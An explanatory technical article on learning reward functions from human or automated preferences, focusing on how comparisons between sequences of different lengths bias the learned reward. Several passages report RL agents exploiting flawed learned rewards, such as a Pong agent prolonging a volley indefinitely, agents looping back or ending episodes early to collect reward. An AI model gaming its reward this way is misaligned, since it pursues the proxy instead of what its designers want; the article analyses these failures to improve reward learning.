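# Learning reward signals from preferences between sequences of different lengths

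## How a reward is learned by comparing two sequences

Reward learning from preferences is a family of machine-learning methods that turn judgements of the form "this one is better than that one" into a numerical reward, which a system can then learn to maximise. The judge may be a person or another program, and the things compared may be stretches of robot movement, a second or two of a video game, or two answers from a language model. These methods are useful because people can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't score or perform. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Hardly anyone could demonstrate how it should move, but most people can watch two short clips of it and pick the better one.

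Developers now train language models in much the same way, but the two items in a comparison rarely have the same length. Developers therefore have to choose how a score should depend on length, and several choices are defensible.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error to collect reward. At every step the system is in a *state*, takes an *action*, and lands in a new state. For a simulated walking robot the state is roughly the positions and speeds of its joints, and the action is a set of forces on them. The *step reward* is a number for one action in its state. In a standard simulated walking task, as Yu, Wan and colleagues describe it in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), engineers build that number from survival, forward movement and a charge for effort. A *policy* is the rule by which the system acts: for each state,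 it gives a probability to each possible action. The *return* is the total of the step rewards along the way, and training means looking for a policy $\pi$ whose expected return is high:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the step reward, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Later rewards count for less when $\gamma$ is below 1. In work on text, $\gamma$ is usually 1, so the rewards are just added together.

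A *sequence*, also called a trajectory, is an ordered series of states and actions. A *clip*, or segment, is a short piece cut from a sequence for comparison.

Text generation fits the same description. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the state as the prompt plus all the tokens so far, and the action as the next token. Given the prompt "Name a French city", the first action might be "Lyon". The second state is then the prompt followed by "Lyon", and the second action might be a special token that ends the text. The policy is the language model itself, which assigns probabilities to possible next tokens.

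Generating text differs from controlling a robot in two ways. First, nothing in the environment is random. In *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, Han and Hu (2026) describe each new state as the old text with one token appended, until the end token leads to a final state with no further reward. Second, the policy's actions determine when the text ends, whereas a robot in a simulator often runs for a fixed number of steps whatever it does.

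One can also ignore the tokens and treat the entire response as a single action with one reward, which is called the "bandit" view. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues contrast it with the token-by-token view in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and observe that the bandit view requires no exploration of how the environment behaves, because the transitions in text are deterministic. In *From r to Q\** (2024), Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues point out that developers commonly learn the reward as though a response were one action and then train the policy token by token, which they call a contradiction. This mix of views is why questions about whole texts and questions about single tokens are often hard to separate in this literature.

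### Justifying demonstrations and explaining preferences

Engineers usually write the reward by hand for simulators, but nobody knows how to write one for scrambling an egg or writing a helpful answer. An older approach is to infer, from demonstrations, the reward that an expert was maximising. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed this as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour.

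Inverse reinforcement learning has no unique answer, because a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell call this degeneracy. In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere, so every policy earns nothing and all are equally good. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore needs a way to choose among rewards, and Yu and colleagues describe two. Early methods looked for a reward under which the demonstrations beat every other policy by as wide a margin as possible. *Maximum-entropy* methods instead assume that the probability of a demonstrated sequence grows exponentially with its return, and fit the reward that makes the observed demonstrations most likely. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that an algorithm can still find a policy that performs close to the expert, as measured by the expert's own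 unknown reward, even when it never recovers that reward.

A policy learned through inverse reinforcement learning can be, at best, roughly as good as the demonstrator. If the demonstrator drives badly, a reward that makes that driving look near-optimal will teach bad driving. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes inverse reinforcement learning, which seeks a reward that *justifies* the demonstrations, from learning from rankings, which seeks one that *explains* why some sequences rank above others. Both sequences in a pair may be poor, because the reward only has to be higher for the better one. If the reward picks up the features that made the difference, a policy trained on it may outperform every sequence in the data. Comparisons also rule out the all-zero reward, which gives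 both sequences the same total when the judge has said that they differ.

One label fixes only the order of the two sequences' scores. How much remains ambiguous after many labels depends on the rule that connects scores to labels.

### The Bradley–Terry model

The simplest such rule would be strict: the preferred sequence must have the higher score. Real judges contradict each other and sometimes themselves, and a strict rule has no way to absorb that. The usual remedy is to let the scores set a probability. In the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, every item $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i>0$, and a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Write each strength as $p_i=e^{s_i}$, so that the score $s_i$ can be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{s_i}$ gives

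$$P(i\succ j)=\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}=\sigma(s_i-s_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half when the scores are equal. Christiano and colleagues compare it to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. In what follows $s$ is always the *sequence score*, the single number that stands for a whole sequence in a comparison.

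(The rule is a close relative of the maximum-entropy assumption. If the probability of a sequence is proportional to the exponential of its return, and the choice narrows to just two sequences, the normalising constant cancels and the Bradley–Terry formula is what remains, with returns as scores.)

The Bradley-Terry formula rests on assumptions about the judges, which Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) set out in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Each response has a fixed true value. Each annotator sees that value with some personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. The difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution. Using a Gaussian distribution instead gives an older model, due to Thurstone, with a very similar curve. The exact shape of the curve is therefore partly a convenience, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model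 only needs to get the order right to pick out good responses, which other classifiers can also do. None of these assumptions concerns where the scores come from, so the formula can be applied to any two numbers.

Language-model training also uses the model well beyond its original purpose. Sun and colleagues count 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons on a public leaderboard, which is plenty to estimate one score per chatbot. In reward learning, each response typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. Developers instead fit a function, normally a neural network, that computes a score from the content of the sequence. Every comparison then helps estimate the same parameters, and the function can score texts that no one has compared.

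Fitting it is ordinary maximum likelihood. Call the preferred sequence $w$ and the other $l$. The probability of all the labels together is the product of the terms $\sigma(s_w-s_l)$, one for each pair. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign turns maximising into minimising, so each pair contributes the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l)=\log\big(1+e^{\,s_l-s_w}\big)$$

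This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that predicts which of two sequences the judge preferred. In its general form, the label is a number $\mu$ between 0 and 1, and the loss is $-\mu\log P-(1-\mu)\log(1-P)$, where $P$ is the predicted probability that the first sequence is preferred. A clear preference for the first sequence sets $\mu=1$, which gives the line above. Christiano and colleagues recorded a tie as $\mu=\tfrac12$. They also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one option is plainly better.

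### One update, with numbers

Suppose the current reward function scores the preferred text at 1.0 and the other at 0.4. The difference is 0.6, so the predicted probability that the first text is preferred is $\sigma(0.6)\approx 0.646$, which is on the correct side of 0.5 but not far above it. The loss is $-\log 0.646\approx 0.44$.

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-(1-\sigma(z))$, so

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_w}=-(1-0.646)\approx-0.35,\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial s_l}\approx+0.35$$

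Gradient descent moves each quantity against its derivative. The preferred text's score goes up and the other's goes down, by equal amounts. With a step size of 1 applied directly to the scores, they become about 1.35 and 0.05, the predicted probability rises to 0.79, and the loss falls to 0.24. The next push would be weaker, because the factor $1-\sigma$ is now only 0.21. Had the judge preferred the text with 0.4, the loss would have been 1.04 and the push 0.65, nearly twice as strong and in the opposite direction. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the function gets wrong or finds close. (In practice the update changes the network's parameters, and the two scores move as a consequence, along with the scores of every similar text.)

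This calculation depends only on the difference $s_w-s_l$, so scores of 101.0 and 100.4 give the same probability, loss and gradients as 1.0 and 0.4. Lambert (2025) states in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding one constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. When both texts answer the same prompt, the constant may even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward function could score all answers to one question near 5 and all answers to another near −3, and comparisons within a prompt would not reveal the offset. Sun and colleagues prove a matching result in the other direction, that with enough comparisons and under some smoothness conditions, the estimated reward approaches the true one up to an unknown additive constant. The labels do carry information about scale, or how far apart the scores should be. For example, doubling the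 scores from 1.0 and 0.4 to 2.0 and 0.8 raises the predicted probability from 0.65 to 0.77.

### From the reward to a policy

The learned reward function replaces the reward an environment would supply, so any standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can use it. In the robot and game tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the policy acted, the learned function assigned a reward to each step, and the algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the total. People then compared clips of the new behaviour, which kept the policy from exploiting errors in an outdated reward function. Because comparisons do not determine the absolute level of the rewards, the researchers normalised them to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation before the algorithm used them.

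For text, the usual arrangement pays the whole score at the end token and nothing before it. The basic training rule, REINFORCE, follows the gradient

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

in which $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a response that the model has written, and $R$ its score. Since $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual tokens, one score multiplies the term for every token in the response. To cut down noise, developers commonly sample several responses to a prompt and subtract the group's average score from each. If two responses score 1.0 and 0.4, the average is 0.7, and their weights are +0.3 and −0.3: every token of the first becomes somewhat more likely in its context, and every token of the second somewhat less.

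Scores of 101.0 and 100.4 would give the same two weights. Even without the subtraction, a constant has no effect on average, because the expected value of $\nabla\log\pi$ is zero. So the constant that the comparisons could not determine does no harm in the basic version of this stage either. In large systems, the program that writes the samples often differs slightly from the policy being trained. Engineers correct for this by weighting samples with a probability ratio, which they usually truncate or clip. Han and Hu point out that after clipping, a constant shift in the reward does change the gradient.

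The objective normally also includes a penalty for deviating from a reference policy, often the language model as it was before this stage. Rafailov and colleagues write this penalty token by token, so even in the standard method each token gets its own number, though the human judgement is still applied only at the end.

### Two texts and one label

Suppose a reader compares two responses to a prompt, one with 40 tokens and one with 120, and prefers one of them. The loss requires a score for each response, but the reader has given only a preference, without scoring either response or saying which tokens mattered. We therefore have to choose how to define the scores. If they are built from step rewards, adding a constant to every step reward can affect the comparison, because the constant is counted three times as often for the longer response.

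Researchers score the two sequences in four main ways. The most direct is to add up the step rewards, 40 for one text and 120 for the other, just as for two clips of robot movement. Yang and colleagues keep the step rewards but change the *aggregation function*, the rule that combines them, so that a text's score is the average of its token rewards or is close to the best or worst of them. Most developers of language models use no step rewards and instead train a network to give one score to the complete response, given the prompt. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still describes this as the standard method, and any correction for length is a separate step. The fourth method treats the preference label as a judgment of the decisions made, and scores a sequence by how far each action fell short of the best one available at that point.

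## Adding up step rewards over clips of equal length

An agent in reinforcement learning maximises the sum of its step rewards, so a natural way to learn a reward from comparisons is to score each clip by the same sum, called its *partial return*. Christiano and colleagues build this into their definition of the problem. They say that a reward function *generates* a person's preferences if, whenever two clips differ in partial return, the person prefers the one with the higher partial return. An agent that collects a high total reward is then doing what the person wants.

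Adding up step rewards also reduces the human effort needed. The judge only has to say which of two short clips is better, but the fitted function gives a reward for every step, including steps in episodes that nobody has watched. A few seconds of human attention to a clip of 25 steps can therefore shape behaviour over episodes of a thousand steps. For this to work, the two clips in a comparison should have the same number of steps, as they do in nearly all of the best-known experiments.

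### Learning from clips of one or two seconds

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy and the reward function at the same time and collected labels throughout. Each clip lasted 1.5 seconds in the simulated robot tasks, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task, and 1.7 seconds in the Atari games, or 25 steps. They added up the rewards in each clip without discounting, in effect assuming that the person doesn't care when in the clip something happens.

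The reward function was an *ensemble*, the average of three networks that each trained on a different random resample of the labels. To choose which pairs to have labeled, the program drew ten times as many as it needed and kept those for which the three networks' predictions differed most, although this hurt performance in some tasks. Two standard algorithms, TRPO for the robots and A2C for the games, trained the policy on the predicted rewards.

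The human judges, mostly contractors, were instructed to judge only what they saw happen in the clip. In the games, they were to ignore whether one agent had more lives or had reached a later level, and to treat a clip that began after the agent's death as average play. A partial return also ignores everything outside the clip, so these instructions brought the judgments closer to what the model assumes.

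With 700 labels, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward in all eight robot tasks. Human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as labels computed from the true reward, except in one task where they did better. The seven games were harder. With 5,500 human labels, the agent learned substantially on most of them but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, where short clips can be confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, human labels beat training on the real score because the judges gave credit for any progress towards passing another car. Each human-label result is a single run. A one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, for which no reward function existed, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of human time.

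The researchers also tried single-step clips in the robot tasks, but would have needed far more comparisons to get the same results. Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. People needed some time to understand even a very short clip, and beyond a certain length, the time they took to judge a clip grew in proportion to its length. The researchers aimed for the shortest clips in that proportional range.

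### Clips from ranked demonstrations

That method needs a person available throughout training. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), which Brown and colleagues introduced, needs only a small set of demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Twelve demonstrations form 66 pairs, which is very few for training a neural network. To get more, T-REX draws two demonstrations at random, cuts a clip from each, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked demonstration as better.

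Nobody judges these clips, and some of the labels must be wrong, since a poor run can contain a good stretch. The method relies on the errors averaging out over thousands of pairs. When Brown and colleagues scrambled the ranking of demonstrations for the Hopper robot, the results held up until about 15% of the pairs were in the wrong order.

For the robot tasks, every demonstration had 1,000 steps. The researchers cut 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips and used them to train an ensemble of five networks. The networks' average output, plus a standard penalty for effort, was the reward for PPO, another common training algorithm. On the HalfCheetah robot, the best demonstration in the weakest set travelled 12.5 units, and the T-REX policy travelled 46.9. With the strongest set, the best demonstration travelled 89.9 units and the policy 143.4. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the method failed with the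 better of its two sets, where the best demonstration travelled 54.6 units and the learned policy only 7.3.

Atari demonstrations are whole games, which can differ in length, so summing rewards over them would have mixed up how well the player played with how long the game lasted. Brown and colleagues avoided this on seven of their eight Atari games by cutting 6,000 pairs of clips, each between 50 and 100 observations long. The two clips in each pair were the same length, and the clip from the better game had to start at the same time step as the other or later. This worked better than random starting points. They suggest this is because it avoids comparing a late stretch of a bad game with the opening of a good one, and because it encourages rewards that rise as the game progresses.

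I have one caution about the second reason. If the clip from the better game never starts earlier than the other clip, a network can get many labels right just by giving higher rewards to scenes from late in a game. Elapsed time can then influence the reward even though the clips are equally long.

The exception was Enduro, where a policy trained on short clips scored no points, so the researchers instead compared 2,000 pairs of whole games, keeping only every third to sixth frame. This procedure does not ensure that the two sequences in a pair are equally long.

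The resulting policies beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games. In Breakout, the best demonstration scored 32 and T-REX scored 221. In Hero, a maze game, T-REX scored zero. These results somewhat overstate T-REX's performance, because the demonstrations were ranked by their true scores and each figure is the best of three training runs. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations from video instead, T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five games.

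A follow-up, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), also removes the need for human ranking. Its algorithm, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy unranked demonstrations. It then makes the policy worse by replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones, and ranks the resulting sequences from least to most noise. The Atari experiments used five noise levels, with 20 games at each. The remaining steps follow T-REX. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of nine tasks, all except Pong, again taking the best of three runs.

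### Adding a constant to every step

Suppose we add the same number $c$ to every step reward. If the preferred clip has $n_w$ steps and the other has $n_l$, the difference between their scores becomes

$$s'_w-s'_l=\sum_{t=1}^{n_w}(r^w_t+c)-\sum_{t=1}^{n_l}(r^l_t+c)=(s_w-s_l)+c\,(n_w-n_l)$$

If both clips have 50 steps, the last term is zero for any $c$, so comparing such clips can't determine $c$, however many comparisons there are. But with texts of 120 and 40 tokens, a $c$ of 0.01 changes the difference by 0.8, which is enough to raise a 50% preference probability to 69%.

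The D-REX paper offers a geometric way to see this. If the step reward is a weighted sum of features, each candidate reward function is a point in the space of weights, and each comparison rules out the points on one side of a plane. In an idealised case with random planes, each comparison halves the set of wrong candidates, so seven comparisons remove about 99% of them. But $c$ is the weight on a feature that equals 1 at every step, and that feature's total over a clip is the clip's length. When the clips are equally long, every plane is parallel to the $c$ axis, so the comparisons don't reduce the uncertainty about $c$.

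Adding a constant $c$ to every step's reward changes the undiscounted return of a $T$-step episode by $cT$. If every episode has the same length (a *fixed horizon*), every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy remains the best. If episodes can end early or late (a *variable horizon*), a positive $c$ gives the agent an incentive to keep going, and a negative $c$ gives it an incentive to stop.

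A robot that has to reach a door might have a true reward of −1 per step until it gets there. A direct route of 20 steps then earns −20, and a roundabout route of 100 steps earns −100. If the learned reward is 2 too high at every step, the same routes earn +20 and +100, and the robot does best by never reaching the door. Equal-length clips taken before it arrives all have the same total under either reward, so comparing them cannot reveal the mistake.

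In practice, a routine engineering decision often sets $c$. Christiano and colleagues shifted rewards to a mean of zero, which was harmless because they had removed variable-length episodes. In a task where episodes could end early, the same shift would give below-average steps negative rewards, and an agent stuck among such steps would gain by ending the episode. For the Atari games, T-REX and D-REX instead pass the reward through the logistic function, whose output is always positive, so every extra step adds to the total. Because the function is nonlinear, it does more than shift the rewards by a constant.

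Brown and colleagues recognised that D-REX might do well on Atari merely because its reward was positive and games usually favour staying alive. As a control, they trained an agent without demonstrations on a reward of +1 for every time step. It reached moderate to good scores on several games, but didn't learn to play Enduro or Seaquest, where the episode continues even if the agent does nothing. D-REX did better than the control on every game except Pong. So D-REX's reward contains more than a survival bonus, although the control suggests that beating a demonstrator on Atari is weaker evidence of a well-learned reward than it first appears.

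Pong causes problems in all three lines of work, probably because a long game of Pong is not necessarily a good one. The reward T-REX learned for Pong favoured longer games with no clear winner. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, their agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it kept the same volley going almost indefinitely.

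### The sign of the reward in imitation learning

The same problem arises in adversarial imitation learning, which uses no comparisons. A classifier, the *discriminator*, learns to tell an expert's steps from the agent's, and the agent earns reward for steps that look like the expert's. Let $D$ be the discriminator's probability that a step came from the expert. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that two common formulas for turning $D$ into a reward have opposite signs. The first, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so it acts as a bonus for survival, while the second, $\log D$, is never positive, so it penalizes every step and cannot express a survival bonus.

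They illustrate this with three states: a start, a middle and a goal. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A second policy goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again, and then to the goal. Under the positive formula, a fully trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for moving from start to middle, 0.48 for moving from middle to goal, and zero for the step back, which the expert never takes. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent earns more by looping back than by copying the expert.

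A third formula, from an algorithm called AIRL, can give positive or negative rewards, but it has a similar problem early in training. The discriminator easily identifies an untrained agent's behavior, so most rewards are negative at first and the agent often learns to end the episode quickly.

This happens because these algorithms implicitly give a reward of zero to everything after the episode ends, while the level of the rewards before the end depends on the formula. Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by also learning a reward for the state after the end. The discriminator's input then includes whether the expert's episodes end there, and the agent can compare the learned value of stopping with the value of continuing. In the algebra above, a constant added to every step now also applies after the end, so it no longer favours long or short episodes.

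### Information in the end of an episode

A second problem with variable horizons is that a good result proves less about the learned reward. In many simulators, an episode stops when the robot falls over or the player dies. The choice to end the episode there carries information about the task. An agent with positive rewards will learn not to fall even if no judge has ever said that falling is bad.

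Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes so that the agent could learn what to do only from human feedback. In the robot tasks, they replaced termination with a penalty for leaving the permitted range of positions, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the comparisons. In the games, they hid lost lives and the ends of episodes from the agent, so that it experienced one continuous episode.

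The open-source library imitation, which implements imitation and reward learning methods, makes this practice the default. Training stops with an error if a user runs the method of Christiano and colleagues, or either of two adversarial methods, on a task whose episodes can vary in length. The documentation gives two standard test problems as examples. In CartPole the episode ends when a pole falls over, and in MountainCar it ends when a car reaches the top of a hill. An algorithm can solve either one by learning only the sign of the reward, so one that happens to favour the right sign will look better than an unbiased one. The documentation also cites a result from Kostrikov and colleagues in which GAIL, an adversarial method, reached a third of expert performance without any demonstrations.

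The library's developers also argue that learning a reward for the state after the episode ends corrects the bias towards one sign but doesn't stop the leak, because all the algorithms can then exploit the termination condition equally well. Users can override the error, and the developers accept some reasons for doing so. For example, if a robot has to solve a Rubik's cube and the episode ends when the robot falls over, the ending reveals very little about the task. Even then, the developers want researchers to disclose the leak.

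The same solution isn't available for text, because the end token is one of the policy's own actions and knowing when to stop is part of writing a good answer. Padding the shorter text with zero-reward steps would make the lengths match, but it would only set the value of stopping to zero by convention.

### Comparing sums of different lengths

Comparisons between sequences of different lengths do provide information about $c$. Each pair contributes $-(1-\sigma(s_w-s_l))(n_w-n_l)$ to the derivative of the loss with respect to $c$, so training on the pair raises $c$ when the preferred sequence is longer and lowers it when the preferred sequence is shorter. At the best fit these contributions sum to zero, which means that the preferred sequences are longer than the others, on average, by as much as the model predicts.

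This would be the right behaviour if judges added up the value of each step. But any association between length and preference affects the fitted $c$. Longer answers may contain more useful facts, or hurried judges may take length as a sign of effort, and either could produce the same labels and therefore the same $c$.

The problem is worse if judges combine steps in some other way. Suppose a judge cares only about the average quality of a text, and so is indifferent between 40 and 120 tokens of equal quality. If each token is worth 0.1, the sums are 4 and 12, and a tie requires $c=-0.1$. If each token is worth 0.3, the sums are 12 and 36, and a tie requires $c=-0.3$. No single constant fits both pairs. A compromise of −0.2 puts the shorter text 8 points ahead in the first pair and the longer text 8 points ahead in the second, which the Bradley–Terry model treats as near-certain preferences.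 A policy trained on this reward would shorten weak texts and lengthen good ones, even though the judge doesn't care about length.

A reward function can avoid the mismatch if each token's reward may depend on all the text before it. Each reward can then equal the change in the judge's overall opinion at that token, so the rewards can add up to any final score. However, they no longer measure the quality of individual steps, and a network may not be able to learn them from whole-text labels alone.

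### How long a clip should be

Using clips of equal length still requires choosing that length. Christiano and colleagues chose it by looking at how long people took to judge clips. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) analyse the choice statistically in *SP3O*. Their algorithm trains a policy directly from comparisons of clips, without fitting a reward function first, so the analysis applies to reward learning only by analogy. The judge in their model sums the discounted rewards in a clip, rather than the plain rewards, and adds an estimate of how well things will go afterwards, because people seem to care about where a clip ends up. For instance, people may prefer an agent approaching its goal to one moving away, even if both were equally close on average.

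Let $L$ be the clip length, $N$ the total number of steps that the judge watches, and $\nu$ the largest error in the judge's estimate of the future. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error in estimating a policy's value from the clips is, with probability $1-\delta$, at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{L\,\log(2/\delta)\,/\,N}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\nu\,\gamma^{L-1}$$

As $L$ increases, the first term grows because the same viewing budget yields fewer clips, and the second term shrinks because the judge's guess about the future starts later and is discounted more. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 96% of the error $\nu$ remains with a 5-step clip and about 68% with a 40-step clip. A larger budget reduces only the first term, so the best clip length should increase with the budget.

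Assmus and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with episodes of 1,000 steps, clip lengths from 5 to 40 and six viewing budgets. Averaged over 4,000 random seeds, the best clip length rose with the budget, in line with the formula. However, the judge was simulated. It computed its preferences from the true reward and used the reward the agent later collected as its estimate of the future. The experiment therefore supports the existence of a trade-off but doesn't show which clip length is best for people.

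Even when two clips were the same length, fewer steps remained after the one nearer the end of its episode, so the researchers counted the same number of future steps for both. They also left out robot tasks in which episodes very often end early.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a language model to write less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the judge, and compared single sentences instead of whole passages. With passages of up to 64 tokens, SP3O beat Online DPO and performed about as well as P3O, both of which compare whole passages. With longer passages, SP3O reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, while the other two slowed down. Because sentences vary in length, the researchers averaged the log-probabilities of the tokens in each sentence instead of adding them up.

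## Replacing the sum with an average, maximum or minimum

When a sequence's score is the sum of its step rewards, its length affects every comparison. This suits a robot that should stay upright for as long as possible. Yang and colleagues argue that text is often different, because a good summary need not be long and, in some tasks, one well-chosen token contributes more than several mediocre ones. They keep a reward for every token but choose the aggregation function to suit the task.

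The choice of function depends on how the judge is assumed to evaluate a text. An average suits a judge who responds to the text's general quality, and a minimum would suit one who marks it down for its worst passage. A maximum suits a task in which one excellent token can determine the judgment. Yang and colleagues give the example of writing short prompts that help a language model classify text. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, a program attaches a few tokens to each review and asks the model to fill in a missing word. The prompts that work best look like lists of keywords, such as "scene filmmaking rated comedian Grade", so it is plausible that a single keyword accounts for most of a prompt's effect.

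A developer could also learn from the data how much weight to give each step. Yang and colleagues mention a robotics method that learns these weights along with the step rewards. The method assumes that both sequences have the same length. It also has to learn the weights from the same labels as the rewards, whereas fixed functions such as the average need no extra training.

### The formulas

Let a text have $T$ tokens with step rewards $r_1,\dots,r_T$, each between 0 and 1. Let $C$ be the average length of the texts in the comparison. Yang and colleagues define three alternatives to the sum:

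$$s^{\text{avg}}=\frac{C}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

$$s^{\text{max}}=C\,\tau\,\log\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{\,r_t/\tau}$$

$$s^{\text{min}}=-C\,\tau\,\log\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{-r_t/\tau}$$

The second and third formulas are the *soft maximum* and *soft minimum*. As the temperature $\tau$ approaches zero, they approach $C$ times the largest reward and $C$ times the smallest, respectively. A true maximum would depend on one token, so each comparison would adjust only that token's reward. The soft maximum lets every token contribute, with more weight on tokens with higher rewards. Yang and colleagues set $\tau=2$ in their experiments.

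The scores then go into the same loss as before. (With more than two texts, a ranking loss takes its place, and for two texts it reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.)

Suppose that text A has 4 tokens with a reward of 0.9 each, and text B has 10 tokens with a reward of 0.5 each. The average length is $C=7$. With $\tau=2$, the four functions give these results:

| Aggregation function | Score of A | Score of B | Predicted probability that the judge prefers A |
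|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3.6 | 5.0 | 0.20 |
| Average | 6.3 | 3.5 | 0.94 |
| Soft maximum | 25.7 | 35.7 | 0.00004 |
| Soft minimum | −13.1 | −28.7 | 0.9999998 |

Every token in A is better than every token in B, so a true maximum and a true minimum would both rank A above B, with the same scores as the average. The sum and the soft maximum rank B above A.

### Why the sum favours the longer text

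B has the higher sum because the step rewards can't be negative, so an extra token can never lower the total. If the rewards could go below zero, the function could apply the constant shift from the previous section. Subtracting 0.6 from each token's reward would make the sums 1.2 for A and −1.0 for B.

A sum of such rewards can still rank a short text first, but only if its average reward is much higher. A's average has to be more than 2.5 times B's, because B has 2.5 times as many tokens. The bias exists even before training. A function that gives every token 0.5 scores A at 2 and B at 5, which corresponds to a 95% predicted probability that the judge prefers B. Yang and colleagues make the same point with texts of 5 and 15 tokens, where every token has a reward of 1. The sums are 5 and 15, while the average-based score they use is 10 for both.

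### What the factor C does

Dividing by $T$ removes the direct effect of length. Yang and colleagues also multiply by $C$ to keep scores about the same size as they were with the sum, so that a developer who switches to the average needn't retune the other settings.

With rewards between 0 and 1, some factor of this kind is necessary. Two plain averages can differ by at most 1, so without the factor the function could never assign a probability above 0.73, however clear the judge's preference. In the example, the plain averages of 0.9 and 0.5 give A a probability of 0.60, compared with 0.94 when $C=7$.

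$C$ affects how much a given difference in average reward counts, but not which text scores higher, because both texts in a comparison have the same $C$. Suppose the average rewards of two texts differ by 0.01. If their lengths are 4 and 10 tokens, $C$ is 7, the scores differ by 0.07, and the better text gets a probability close to 50%. If their lengths are 40 and 120 tokens, $C$ is 80, the scores differ by 0.8, and the probability is 69%. The formula therefore assumes that judges notice much smaller differences in average quality when the texts are long. Yang and colleagues don't argue for this assumption, which follows from the rescaling.

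A text's score also depends on the text it is compared with. A scores 6.3 against B, but it would score 3.6 against another text of 4 tokens, so the scores are only good for comparing texts within one group. The language model trains on the token rewards, which don't have this problem.

### The soft forms depend on length

If all the tokens in a text have the same reward $r$, the sum inside the logarithm is $T e^{r/\tau}$, and the formulas simplify to

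$$s^{\text{max}}=C\,(r+\tau\log T),\qquad s^{\text{min}}=C\,(r-\tau\log T)$$

So the soft maximum adds a bonus that grows with length, and the soft minimum subtracts a penalty of the same size. In the example, the difference in quality favours A by $7\times 0.4=2.8$ points. The difference in length is worth $7\times 2\times\log(10/4)\approx 12.8$ points and favours B under the soft maximum and A under the soft minimum, so it determines the result in both cases.

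Sometimes no amount of training can overcome this effect. Since every reward lies between 0 and 1, the soft maximum of a text with $T$ tokens lies between $C\tau\log T$ and $C(\tau\log T+1)$. The ranges for two texts stop overlapping once the longer text has more than $e^{1/\tau}$ times as many tokens as the shorter one. For $\tau=2$ that ratio is about 1.65. Above that ratio, the soft maximum ranks the longer text first and the soft minimum ranks the shorter text first, whatever rewards the network assigns. If a judge prefers A, the network could give every token in A a reward of 1 and every token in B a reward of 0, and the soft maximum would still give A a probability of only 0.003.

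Yang and colleagues recommend the soft minimum for summaries partly because it "is not confounded by individual lengths". That's true of a hard minimum when the token rewards are equal, but it isn't true of the formula they give. (Even a hard minimum has an indirect connection with length, because a longer text has more chances to contain a bad token. If token rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, the expected minimum would be 0.20 for 4 tokens and 0.09 for 10. A judge who objects to mistakes might well want that.)

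The repair is simple. Replacing the sum inside the logarithm with an average gives

$$C\,\tau\,\log\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}e^{\,r_t/\tau}\Big)$$

which equals $Cr$ for equal rewards at any length. The criticism applies to the published formula, and software that took the average inside the logarithm would avoid it.

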